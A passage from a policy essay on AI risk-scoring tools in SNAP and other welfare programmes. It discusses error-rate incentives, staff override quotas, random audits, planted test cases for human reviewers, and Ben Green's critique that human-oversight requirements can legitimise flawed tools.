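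FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, argues that Congress created SNAP's quality control in 1977 to diagnose problems, not to punish states. Tying some money to the results need not make the diagnosis unreliable, but the amounts now at stake mean that a state can lose a lot of money when its reviewers report errors honestly.

### AI tools to lower the error rate

States are buying AI tools to find errors before those errors count against the states. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, by Blake, describes several of these tools, drawing on an investigation by Proof News. Michigan's tool combines AI with fixed rules to look for mistakes before staff approve a case. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, an average of less than $9 a case. The state has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case.

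Nevada spent about $1 million on software from the company SAS that gives each case a risk score. SAS reported that the software helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says the software has not caused wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning.

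The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked the state for evidence that its tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language. The group is concerned that the state has an incentive to deny benefits in error, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Michigan has reason to be careful because its unemployment system falsely accused people of fraud.

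States could test these tools cheaply because they already draw the random samples. If they recorded the tool's output for every sampled case, they could use the sample of households on benefits to find errors the tool missed, and the sample of denials to see how often a flag preceded a wrong refusal.

The sample of denials would need a more thorough review than it gets now. Suppose the tool wrongly flags a job the applicant never had, and a caseworker demands a payslip from it. The applicant can't supply one, so the state refuses the claim for missing documents. A reviewer who checks only whether the file supports that reason may mark the refusal correct. Reviewers should also ask whether the caseworker had good grounds to demand the document. To learn whether the tool improves decisions overall, a state would also need a hold-out group of cases decided without it.

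### Targets for staff and advance notice

Individual officials face incentives too. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and managers expect staff to override no more than 5%. Even if staff notice every mistake, they can correct only 50 without exceeding the limit. If managers instead expect at least 50 overrides and only 20 recommendations are wrong, staff will have to reject at least 30 good ones to meet the minimum.

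Managers can have this effect without setting a number. According to EDPS, managers in some Polish job centres discouraged or even prohibited changes to the profile the system assigned, because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically matched income records to claim back welfare payments, performance targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. Many employees processed the notices without reviewing them properly.

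EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The researchers found that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An agency that wants staff to challenge its model therefore has to show them that it values their doing so.

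If an agency measures staff performance at all, it should use the share of correct decisions in a random sample of cases, including those where staff agreed with the model. It should also look for causes of error outside the official's control, such as a heavy caseload or a confusing screen.

Staff must not know in advance which cases auditors will review. Suppose officials normally get 5% of decisions wrong but halve that rate on files they know will be audited. The audit will then find an error rate of 2.5%, and an agency with 20,000 decisions will underestimate its errors by 500. The simplest protection is to draw the sample after the decisions are final. SNAP does this for its caseworkers, but the scandals show that it also has to protect its reviewers, who necessarily know which cases are in the sample.

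### Planted test cases

People tend to become less attentive when a system rarely fails. The EDPS suggests countering this with short tests during ordinary work, including simulated errors. Its example is X-ray security screening, where software inserts fictional images of threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office similarly suggests giving reviewers misleading data that should make them disagree with the AI, which it calls mystery shopping.

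A benefits agency could write 50 fictional claims with wrong recommendations and mix them into the queue. If staff rejected 30 of those recommendations, the error detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. Reviewers would have to examine about 1,250 randomly sampled cases to find 50 wrong recommendations if the model is wrong 4% of the time. Planted cases also need no reference decision, because the agency already knows the correct answer.

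The test needs some fictional claims with correct recommendations, or an official who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. The software must block any payment or letter that a fictional claim would trigger, and the claims should not use a real person's record. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when.

High scores can be misleading because invented errors may be more obvious than real ones, and staff may learn to recognise the fictional claims. Planting many errors can also make staff more alert than usual. The agency should therefore compare the results with a random audit. If staff catch 90% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, the tests are too easy or don't resemble the model's actual mistakes. Planted cases also can't test how staff handle claims they never open. In the running caseload, staff never open unflagged claims, so a fictional one would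 pass without review.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Green argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm even when an agency obeys them. Under a law that restricts "solely" automated decisions, an agency can easily keep a faulty tool by having an official approve its output. Critics may then accept a system they would otherwise have opposed. Michigan and the UK's DWP both defend their models partly by pointing out that a person makes every decision. That is reassuring only if the person often notices when the model is wrong, and neither Michigan nor the DWP has published evidence that this happens.

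Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. If the tool violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or can't be trusted, the agency should reject it, however good the oversight is. Both the justification and the evidence on oversight would need public approval. Green does not want governments to remove human oversight or ban algorithms altogether.

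The case for keeping oversight and testing it is that officials catch some mistakes, as the Allegheny hotline workers did when displayed scores were too low. Random audits and planted cases can measure how many they catch. If the agency has published a minimum detection rate and someone outside the programme can suspend the model, a failure of oversight can be seen and acted on. This answers much of Green's objection that policymakers rely on oversight without evidence that it works.

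It does not answer his objection about legitimacy. A state could catch nearly every overpayment in SNAP and use that record to defend a tool that wrongly turns eligible families away. Good test results can also discourage an agency from fixing the model, a danger the EDPS describes for human oversight in general. An agency that runs its own tests may also be tempted to improve the results the way Virginia and Wisconsin did.

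Green is therefore right to put the justification before the testing. But one approval before launch is not enough, because staff can become less attentive and the model can stop fitting its cases. The approval should expire after a fixed period unless the agency supplies new audit results and people it does not employ have reviewed part of the sample again.
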